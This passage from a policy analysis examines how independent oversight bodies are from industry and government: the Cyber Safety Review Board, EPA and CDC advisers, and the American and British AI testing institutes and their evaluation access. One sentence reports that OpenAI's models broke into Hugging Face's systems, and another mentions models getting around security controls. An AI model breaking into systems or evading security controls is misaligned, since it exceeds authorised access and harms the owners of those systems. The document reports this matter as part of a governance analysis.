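The board's April 2024 report found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul" (summary reproduced in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it years earlier. The company still did not know how the hackers had obtained it. Microsoft published a likely explanation in September 2023 but corrected it only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

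A board with industry members severely criticised a dominant company, and the board members' questions drew out an admission without a subpoena. This is good evidence that industry members don't always protect industry.

Some board members had worked for Microsoft's competitors. Adkins recused herself from the review, but her temporary replacement as deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security software, though he had left the company in 2020. The board also found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, and in May 2024 Google cited the report in a campaign to win Microsoft's customers.

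Representative Andrew Garbarino complained that neither Congress nor the public could see how the Cyber Safety Review Board selected its industry members or decided on recusals. MeriTalk's *Rep. Garbarino Wants More Transparent Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that he also worried companies would refuse to share information with a board that included their competitors. He opposed giving the board subpoena power while those concerns remained, but without that power it depended on those companies to volunteer evidence.

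The competitors' presence would undermine the Microsoft findings only if it had made them wrong or unfair. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. As a major government supplier, Microsoft had commercial reasons to sound sorry, but it also held the evidence it would have needed to contest the facts. Garbarino's point about cooperation is more persuasive, because a less prominent company might have refused to take part without attracting much attention.

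The report is weaker evidence that the board was independent of government. The hackers had read officials' email, so the government members had no obvious reason to avoid criticizing Microsoft. An inquiry into the government's own security would have been a harder test of the board's independence.

### The inquiry into SolarWinds

Biden's order had given the board such a case by making the SolarWinds attack the subject of its first review. In December 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company. About 18,000 customers received the updates, and the hackers used them to get further into nine federal agencies, including DHS, and about 100 companies. Herr (2024) told the Senate that the board "was born from" this attack.

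The board never carried out that review. DHS instead assigned it Log4j, free software in which researchers had found a dangerous flaw in December 2021. The board then reviewed Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers. Both reviews were useful, but neither required the board to examine how Russian hackers had got past DHS, which had convened it.

The department had some good reasons for the change. The Log4j flaw was new and attackers were already using it, while officials said that others had studied SolarWinds closely. DHS also publicly announced that the board would begin with Log4j. This was political control of the agenda, since officials chose the case, but no public evidence shows that they chose it to protect themselves. The department still had a clear conflict of interest, because the hackers had breached it and it helped decide whether anyone would review the breach.

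Microsoft may also have benefited from the change of subject. The SolarWinds hackers had also forged credentials to enter Microsoft cloud accounts, and a former Microsoft engineer later said he had warned the company for years about a weakness they used. A full inquiry in 2022 might have exposed problems in Microsoft's security before the 2023 intrusion. There is no public evidence that Microsoft sought the change, so the case for capture is weak.

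The order asked the board to review a "significant cyber incident" but gave little guidance on which incidents deserved its time, which left officials wide discretion. An article in Lawfare later admitted, "We should have provided much clearer standards."

### Dismissal during the Salt Typhoon review

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese hackers who broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. They obtained call records and listened to some conversations of people in politics. The board had been working on the case for a few weeks when President Trump took office on January 20, 2025. The acting homeland security secretary immediately ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, citing the misuse of resources, and told members they could reapply.

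The order's breadth is evidence that officials did not plan it to stop this particular inquiry. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Federal Cyber Safety Review Board Sacked* (2025) reports that the department also removed the members of an aviation committee created after the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am airliner. But officials chose not to let the board finish its inquiry, although they could have.

The FBI, CISA and allied agencies continued to investigate the hackers, and in August 2025 they published a detailed account of the hackers' methods. The account helped network operators defend themselves, but there was still no public finding on which companies and agencies had failed. So the telephone companies avoided the kind of report that Microsoft had received, whether or not anyone intended to help them.

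As of December 5, 2026, there was no public sign that the government had restored the board. In November, Puri (2026) still treated it as disbanded in a partisan newsletter, *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board*. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that two months earlier Senator Ed Markey had proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI.

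### Scientists with EPA grants

In October 2017 the head of EPA, Scott Pruitt, barred holders of the agency's research grants from serving on its advisory committees. He said that advisers should be financially independent of the agency, and that members of three committees had received $77 million in grants over three years.

The argument has some merit, since a scientist who needs another grant may hesitate to criticise the agency that awards it. But Pruitt exempted state, tribal and local governments that received EPA grants, and he did not impose a similar ban on scientists paid by regulated companies. The rule mainly removed university researchers, many of whom knew the subject well because EPA had paid them to study it.

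Three federal courts ruled against EPA in early 2020:

- In February a New York judge found that the agency had not given a reasoned explanation for the ban.
- In March an appeals court in Boston reversed the dismissal of another challenge, holding that courts could review whether the ban violated FACA.
- In April an appeals court in Washington found that EPA had failed to explain why it was abandoning its earlier view that grants were compatible with committee service.

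EPA gave up the ban that June. None of the courts held that an agency could never exclude grant holders, so a better-explained rule might have survived.

In October 2018 the EPA disbanded a panel of specialists who were helping its clean air committee review the limits on fine particles. Twenty of them met again a year later without the EPA's support and recommended lowering the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to between 8 and 10. But most members of the official committee recommended keeping it at 12, and the EPA did so in 2020.

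The two groups had access to largely the same studies, so the choice of advisers probably affected the advice. This doesn't show that the official committee was wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which was suing EPA over the grant ban, helped the specialists meet, and those who disagreed with the group's purpose may have stayed away. In 2024, under Biden, EPA lowered the limit to 9.

### The vaccine committee

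Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee in June 2025, saying that conflicts of interest had plagued it. But Genevieve Kanter and her colleagues found that about 5% of the committee's members reported a conflict in 2024, down from 43% in 2000.

Kennedy named the first replacements two days after the dismissals. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), the March 2026 ruling that blocked most of the appointments, describes what the new committee took up and two important changes that officials made without it. In *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*, Lee (2025) reports another item, a vote on a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox.

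| Date | Change | Committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Kennedy orders an end to recommending COVID vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children | None |
| June 2025 | Advice against flu vaccines with thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury | New members vote for it |
| September 2025 | Individual decisions replace routine COVID vaccination; no combined vaccine for children under four | New members vote for it |
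| December 2025 | Individual decisions on hepatitis B vaccine for babies whose mothers test negative | New members vote for it, 8 to 3 |
| January 2026 | Routine childhood vaccines fall from 17 to 11 | None |

Thimerosal is the clearest link between the committee's agenda and the official who appointed its members. Kennedy had campaigned against the preservative for years and published a book about it in 2014. The new members voted on thimerosal 15 days after he announced their names. They split over the hepatitis B change, but the dissenters could not stop it.

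Judge Murphy found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Selecting members had usually taken about two years, but Kennedy's department chose the first group in less than four months. Kennedy had also removed medical societies from the working groups that review evidence, calling them "special interest groups".

These facts are strong evidence that Kennedy controlled the committee's direction, but the judge did not decide whether Kennedy, who appointed the new committee, had improperly influenced it. He saw no need to, because he had already found that the committee was probably not fairly balanced.

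The judge blocked 13 of the 15 appointments, which left the committee with too few members to vote. He also suspended the January schedule and the challenged votes. The government appealed only the block on appointments, so the older childhood schedule remains in force whatever the appeals court decides. Raymond reported that, as of the October 2026 hearing, the committee had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. By December 5, there was no public sign of a decision from the appeals court.

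Meanwhile, in June 2026, President Trump ordered the committee and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which it advises, to update the childhood vaccine schedule. A new charter the same month narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and emphasised other ways to prevent disease, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). Its publisher, a society of infectious disease doctors, is one of the plaintiffs. CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* reports that Kennedy's critics fear the charter will let him restrict access further. The department is accepting nominations for new members until the end of December.

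The dispute has also kept ordinary questions off the agenda. Rochelle Walensky, who ran CDC under Biden, cited whether to give an extra early measles dose during the current outbreak and whether to revaccinate older adults against RSV, a respiratory virus. Kennedy's appointments led to the lawsuit, but the judge's choice of remedy also contributed to the delay.

### Does distance from industry make a body independent?

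Distance from industry does not guarantee a body's independence. Few members of the old vaccine committee reported conflicts of interest, yet Kennedy removed them all in a day. The Cyber Safety Review Board had company employees among its members and produced a report that seriously embarrassed Microsoft, but DHS could end its work just as easily.

Distance from industry removes one source of bias, and the votes on FDA's drug committees suggest it can be a large one. But it may increase political control if the companies' former seats go to people who owe their position entirely to an official. Pruitt's ban had the opposite weakness because it addressed dependence on government grants but ignored dependence on industry money.

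### Should elected officials be free to change their advisers?

Advisers are unelected, and their advice reflects their values as well as the facts. An outgoing government can also fill committees with its allies. Kennedy said that unless he removed the vaccine advisers, the Trump administration could not appoint a majority until 2028, because the previous administration had filled most of the seats. Administrations of both parties have dismissed whole committees. Biden's EPA removed all the members of two major science committees in March 2021, saying it wanted to restore their integrity, and Trump's EPA removed all the members of both committees in January 2025.

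The government's lawyers add that judges are poorly suited to choosing advisers. Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, warn that Murphy's review of each member's qualifications could become a model for lawsuits against committees across the government. They argue that a court should return an unlawful decision to the agency and let officials restore the balance. This would keep the choice with people accountable to voters, but it would also let the official who created the imbalance choose again.

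Woodward and Zorn also argue that the committee's recommendations aren't binding until the CDC director adopts them. This weakens the case for replacing every member, because an official who can reject advice doesn't need to change the advisers to get a different policy. But rejecting advice means defending the disagreement in public, while an official who appoints sympathetic members can present the policy as what the experts recommended.

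The argument for government control is stronger when advisers have the power to make decisions. Since 1993 the vaccine committee has decided which vaccines a federal programme provides for children whose families may be unable to afford them. Voters have a better claim to influence that decision, through elected officials, than to influence an estimate of how often a vaccine causes a fever.

Elected officials therefore have a good claim to change their advisers over time, but a much weaker claim to remove them all during an investigation. If 17 advisers served evenly staggered four-year terms, an official who only filled vacancies would appoint about four a year and have a majority in a little over two years. The solution is simpler for a temporary inquiry. DHS could have let the existing members of the Cyber Safety Review Board finish their report on Salt Typhoon and appointed a new board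 for future cases.

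## AI testing institutes and the companies they test

AI testing institutes try to find out what a model could do before its public release, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board investigated attacks after they had happened. The institutes therefore have to ask developers for access to unreleased models. This exposes them to the dependence argument, which holds that a body relying on companies for evidence will favour the risks those companies are willing to document. Officials fund and supervise the institutes, so political control is also possible.

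### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

An evaluation starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer. CAISI, the American institute, signed its first two in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Several other leading developers had no such agreement, since no law required one.

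The developer then supplies the model for testing. Testers need the version customers will get, which usually refuses dangerous requests, to check whether its safeguards work. They also need a version with reduced or removed safeguards to learn how much harm the model could do if those safeguards failed. NIST reported in May 2026 that developers frequently give CAISI such versions. If the developer changes the model again before release, the results describe a slightly different model from the one the public gets.

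The time a developer allows for testing matters because rare failures take many attempts to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of 200, and an expert has to judge each attempt. Testers with time for 100 attempts have about a 39% chance of seeing the failure at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 attempts, the chance is over 99%. A developer that allows a week instead of a month can therefore make a bad result less likely without hiding anything.

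Some tests are exam questions with known answers. Others give the model a task, such as finding a flaw in practice software. A third kind measures "uplift", the extra help a person gets from the model beyond what they already know. Government testers have an advantage over the companies because they have access to secrets about weapons and foreign hackers. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

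The institute shares its results with the developer, which may improve the safeguards, postpone the release or do nothing. Neither CAISI nor its British counterpart, UK AISI, can stop a release.

Publishing the results is the last step, and it doesn't always happen. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published reports on both. The Claude report appeared about four weeks after the model's release, too late to help anyone decide whether to start using the model, but it let outsiders see which risks the testers had examined.

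### What the testers can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the levels of access still used in most of this debate.

| Level | What testers get | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | They write inputs and read the outputs | How the model behaves on the inputs they thought of |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs | How close the model came to a different answer |
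| De facto white-box | They can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights | Most of what full access shows, with less risk of theft |
| White-box | The weights, the model's internal activity and the ability to retrain it | Abilities that ordinary questions may not reveal |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Where a problem came from |

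Outside-the-box access, which covers documents about a model, is separate from the other four kinds of access, so a tester could have all the documents and no access to the model, or the reverse. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside testers of the leading private models had only black-box access and a few documents, as far as the public knew.

They gave several reasons why that was too little. Testers can't try every possible input, so the results depend on which ones they choose. A black-box tester can't study a model separately from the filters around it. And a developer that knows the test questions could adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

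*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to black-box access. It argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query a system, because the results show how that particular system behaves in practice, and that querying avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since a minimum can still be insufficient. *Access Denied* (2025) cites broader research on algorithm audits that identified insufficient access as their main weakness.

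US practice has moved somewhat beyond where it stood in early 2024. Removing a model's safeguards lets testers study the model apart from its filters, which addresses one of the objections, but testers may still be limited to asking questions and reading answers. NIST's announcement does not mention access to the weights or training data of American models.

Developers have good reason to guard a model's weights, because anyone who stole them would have the product. De facto white-box access would reduce that risk. Security is a weaker reason for withholding the results of a company's own tests, which a confidentiality agreement could protect. Those results are probably what an institute needs most when it sets its agenda. Testers may have 30 days to examine a model, and if they don't know what worried the developer's staff, they have to guess where to look.

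### A new name and new instructions

The American institute began under President Biden with "safety" in its name. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign models as well as American ones. The next month, the White House used its AI Action Plan to ask CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions. Lutnick and the White House gave these instructions openly, so they are mostly the kind of direction voters elect a government to provide.

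CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That is about two a month since the first agreements. Only a few of the evaluations have public reports. The renegotiated terms aren't public either, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies gained or lost.

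Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI, so the same small staff is supposed to help the companies and look for faults in their products. Congress removed a similar double role from the Federal Aviation Administration in 1996, when it ended the agency's duty to promote aviation. CAISI's double role gives it an ongoing reason to soften findings to stay on good terms with developers, though no public evidence shows that it has done so.

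### The testing framework of August 2026

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a second route for government testing. It told officials to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The order rules out using any of these measures to create a mandatory licence.

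The order puts the departments of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security in charge. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

The order sets much of the framework's agenda by covering only models with advanced cyber abilities. A model that could give a novice real help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework, without anyone having to argue that pathogens are unimportant. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service lists other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short.

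The White House said on August 3 that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not disclose the measures it would use or when companies would begin (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests assess whether a model can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

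Google, OpenAI and Anthropic saw more than the public did. They reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits, according to a Politico report that Gioino (2026) cites in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. A White House official said the White House was consulting many other firms as well.

Asking developers about a draft is sensible, since they know how long a serious test takes and how to deliver a model securely. The edits would also be the best available evidence of capture or its absence. Granting a company's request for a shorter review or a higher threshold would count against the framework, while rejecting it would count in the framework's favour. Outsiders cannot check because the draft, the edits and the final text are unpublished.

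The word "voluntary" needs some qualification. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide. The government separately asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Developers deciding whether to volunteer have presumably noticed these actions. This weakens the dependence argument in the American case, because a company that stops cooperating may have a lot to lose. But the pressure comes from senior officials, and CAISI's testers can't use export controls to obtain a company's internal reports.

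### The chemistry benchmark

CAISSI also works with companies that write tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds evaluations for governments and businesses, released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. DualChem was the first product of a research agreement that Scale AI and CAISSI announced in February 2025, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

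The questions concern dual-use chemistry, such as a process that might produce either a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 advanced models on them. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. They tended to answer even when they recognised that a question might be dual-use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the danger rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

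According to Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, the company asked the government which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. His account is plausible, but a contractor has reason to present its customer as the one setting the agenda. Scale would also like more of this work, and Fenkell said it could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields.

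Scale has a different conflict of interest, because Meta, which develops advanced models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't learn the answers in training, and the test's value depends on no developer seeing them. There is no public evidence of a leak. CAISSI could reduce the worry by keeping some questions secret from Scale.

### Closer to the White House

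*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that CAISSI had no permanent director that November and had stopped publishing its research. The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told AP that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

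The institute's director lost the job in April, within days of getting it. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISSI. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

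Critics worry that officials could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Companies would then lobby the White House, which would pressure the testers. An informal arrangement makes such pressure harder to detect, because there may be no written instruction for a journalist or senator to request. Kratsios was also a co-chair of PCAST when Trump announced its members, so he may both supervise the testers and help lead the council writing a report on the same risks.

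The counterargument is that an obscure office with $10 million needs powerful support. Officials who see the President's advisers every week may get their warnings heard sooner, and perhaps get more money. Britain's experience offers some support for this. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Jade Leung as both UK AISI's chief technology officer and an adviser to the prime minister, and UK AISI is the better funded of the two institutes and still publishes. Closeness to the head of government therefore does not by itself stop a testing institute from publishing. As of the AP account, however, CAISSI had moved closer to the President but had not gained a larger budget.

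The halt in publication is more worrying than the change in reporting lines, and it came first. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that officials had told the institute to stop publishing its evaluations. An ordinary explanation is that a detailed account of what a model can do to a computer network might help attackers, but this applies much less to a description of methods or a finding that a model's safeguards are adequate. Budd accepted the security concern and asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible".

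In his letter, he praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for reporting security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Those reports may well be accurate and useful, but they are weak evidence of CAISI's independence because they did not harm the interests of American developers or the American government.

### Why OpenAI wanted a better-funded tester

On the day of Trump's order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law. OpenAI asked Congress to make the institute permanent and give it more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once the institute was ready, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. The institute could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without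 penalty. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded.

OpenAI says it wants a stronger inspector because no single company should decide how fast AI advances, and because only the government has the classified knowledge needed to judge some dangers. This is a serious argument, and the proposal calls for yearly independent audits and no blanket protection from liability, which a company merely trying to avoid scrutiny would have left out.

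OpenAI would also benefit. Federal law would override state laws on the same risks, so the company would have one set of rules to follow. A favourable government evaluation would reassure customers. Federal agencies would stop using advanced models that had not gone through a recognised evaluation, which would be a bigger problem for a Chinese developer or a start-up than for a company that has worked with the institute since 2024. That last proposal comes close to what Stigler described, although it could also be good security policy.

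When Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, visited Congress in June, he asked for more money and scientists for testing at the Commerce Department instead of a requirement that the government approve new models, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the proposal, points out that the rule would bind developers only to the extent that the testing institute could keep up with their releases. If its staff can finish three evaluations in a month when five companies each release a model, two models would legally go out untested. The funding request and the deadline therefore have to be judged together. With a budget the size of the British institute's, the deadline might rarely matter, but with $10 million a year, it could make the compulsory test optional.

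In September 2026, OpenAI went further and asked Congress for alignment evaluations that models must pass before deployment, and for prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. OpenAI also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. The September proposal would be much stricter than the June one if someone other than the developer decided which models passed. Between the two proposals, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. It may have changed its position because of what it learned from the break-in, because it wanted to repair its reputation, or both.

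Under the White House's September accord with six developers, Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force on AI, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Companies would then write the standards themselves, and CAISSI might have less say in which dangers they cover.

### The British institute

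UK AISI also grew out of contact with the companies. The Star traces it to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute has since become much larger than its American counterpart.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million, from AP's comparison |
| Staff | About a dozen in 2024 | More than 100 technical staff |
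| Agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Own research in late 2026 | Publication stopped | Publication continues |

The 2024 staff figure comes from Araujo and colleagues, who also noted that critics worry closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality. The AI Security Institute advertises that its staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These alumni know how developers work and where the problems are likely to be. They may also share their former colleagues' ideas about which risks are important. Kwak raises the same concern about financial regulators.

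Britain's agreements with the companies mix safety with economic policy more openly than the American ones. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), from DSIT, the department that houses the institute, covers both security and the government's plan for economic growth through AI. A minister who hopes for new laboratories and cheap access to models has a reason to avoid a quarrel over a bad test result. The companies also help support research. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft joined the institute's Alignment Project, which pays for work on keeping AI systems under control. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) lists seven people on the project's advisory board, including one who works for Google DeepMind and five at universities or a university research institute.

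ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reports that UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Other governments took an interest, and Britain promised to publish advice on evaluating models that July. The public finding was valuable, but Anthropic was already discussing the model's hacking abilities with American officials, so the result did not expose something the company wanted to hide. A published report that embarrassed a partner, as the Cyber Safety Review Board's report embarrassed Microsoft, would be better evidence of independence.

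#### Dropping bias from the remit

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a letter held by UK Parliament (2025), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

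Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the omission alarmed him. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* carries a fuller version of the criticism, which accepts that protecting national security is an essential duty of government but warns that many other harms might go unaddressed, including effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, and argued that using AI models in defence carries security risks of its own.

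Kyle replied that little had changed. He told UK Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that other parts of his department dealt with bias. He was right that weapons and loss of control had been central from the beginning. But Meyer (2025) reported at the time that the original institute also focused partly on societal risks such as misinformation and bias, so the government did remove part of its focus.

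In practice, the institute's agenda has stayed wider than its new name suggests. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, also covered political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. The change seems to have reduced the institute's work on bias more than its work on societal risks in general.

The government announced the new name and a partnership with Anthropic at the same time, but no public evidence shows that Anthropic or any other company asked for the narrower remit. The timing fits Britain's desire for good relations with the new American administration at least as well as it fits capture by industry. Three days earlier, the vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety.

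### Who chose the risks

The evidence allows a rough judgement on several of the choices that the two institutes and their governments have made.

| Choice | Most likely source | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability decides which models the US framework covers | Government | Strong for the order, unknown for the companies' edits |
| Chemistry for CAISSI's first benchmark with Scale | Government | Fair, from the company's own account |
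| Published American tests of Chinese models | Government, helped by feasibility | Strong |
| No published reports on most tests of American models | Companies and government | Fair |
| No work on bias at UK AISI | Government | Strong |
| UK AISI's attention to the most advanced models | Companies and government | Suggestive |

Government direction explains most of CAISI's visible agenda. Feasibility also matters for Chinese models, because many are open-weight, so testers need no permission from the developer and owe it no confidentiality. American companies most clearly influence what CAISI can examine and report, because they decide which model versions and documents to supply, and the 2024 agreements did not provide for public reporting. The government's own halt in 2026 then removed much of the remaining reporting.

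There is reason to suspect that companies influenced UK AISI's founding agenda, but it is hard to prove. The heads of three developers met Prime Minister Sunak before the institute existed, when they were already publicly warning about the dangers of very advanced AI. Many academic scientists were giving the same warning, however, so Sunak might have reached the same view without the meeting. Notes of what the executives asked for would help settle the question. The decision to drop bias from the institute's agenda is much easier to trace, because a minister announced it and defended it in Parliament.

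Technical feasibility pushes both institutes toward risks they can test before a model is released. A team can score a model's answers to a chemistry exam in an afternoon, or watch it attack a practice network overnight, but it can't observe job losses or a slow growth in people's dependence on chatbots before anyone has used the model. To study those harms, researchers would have to follow users for months after release and obtain data on real conversations, which the developer holds. A testing institute can therefore neglect these harms even if no minister or company wants it to.

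OpenAI most wanted CAISSI to study the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI's June proposal asked the institute to treat this as an urgent priority and asked developers to share their own measurements of it. The leading companies are the ones using AI this way, so a serious government effort to measure it would bring more scrutiny of OpenAI than of almost anyone else.

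## Whether differently composed bodies name different AI risks

The American and British testing institutes both concentrate on hacking and weapons, but they also both have government staff and test models from largely the same companies. Other bodies with quite different members have also published lists of AI risks. If executives, academics and officials all name the same dangers, membership may matter less than critics suppose.

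### Four more bodies

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 governments, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Companies also comment, but the writers, who review published research and run no tests, decide on the text.

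The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and the following February appointed its 40 members, who serve as individuals. Under the founding resolution, the panel is to report each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and it decides which risks to include.

The European Commission can appoint up to 60 experts, independent of AI developers, to a scientific panel. The panel can formally alert the Commission's AI Office to a "systemic risk", which EU law defines roughly as large-scale harm arising from the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The EU's list of such risks is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, before choosing the panel, so the panel did not write it. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about 1,000 participants,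 including developers. Signing it is voluntary, but developers who sign use it to show that they are meeting binding legal duties.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. No government supplies its members, money or data, so it is not a joint assessment body. This section includes it because its list of risks is the closest to one written by the leading developers alone.

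| Body | Who appoints | Who sits | Who pays | Who holds the data | Main risks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAST's AI commission | The President | Mostly technology executives | Energy Department | Companies, which share voluntarily | Cybersecurity and infrastructure; biosecurity and dual use; model control and accountability |
| CAISSI | Commerce Department | Federal staff | US government | Developers; security agencies | Cybersecurity; biosecurity; chemical weapons |
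| UK AISI | British government | Government staff, some from AI companies | British government | Developers; security agencies | Cyberattack; chemical and biological misuse; loss of control; persuasion; emotional reliance |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | Mostly academics | British government | Published research | Criminal use of fake content; manipulation; cyberattack; biological and chemical weapons; unreliability; loss of control; jobs; human autonomy |
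| UN scientific panel | General Assembly | 40 experts | UN | Published research | None fixed in the founding resolution |
| EU scientific panel and code of practice | European Commission | Independent experts | EU | Developers, whom the Commission can compel | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; harmful manipulation |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Company representatives | Member companies | Member companies | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; advanced autonomous behaviour |

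The entry for UK AISI comes from its 2025 trends report, and the Forum's from its 2025 guide to classifying risks.

### Eight risks compared

Cyberattack and biological weapons appear on all six lists, including those from the executives' forum, the academics working with Bengio and the officials who wrote PCAST's questions.

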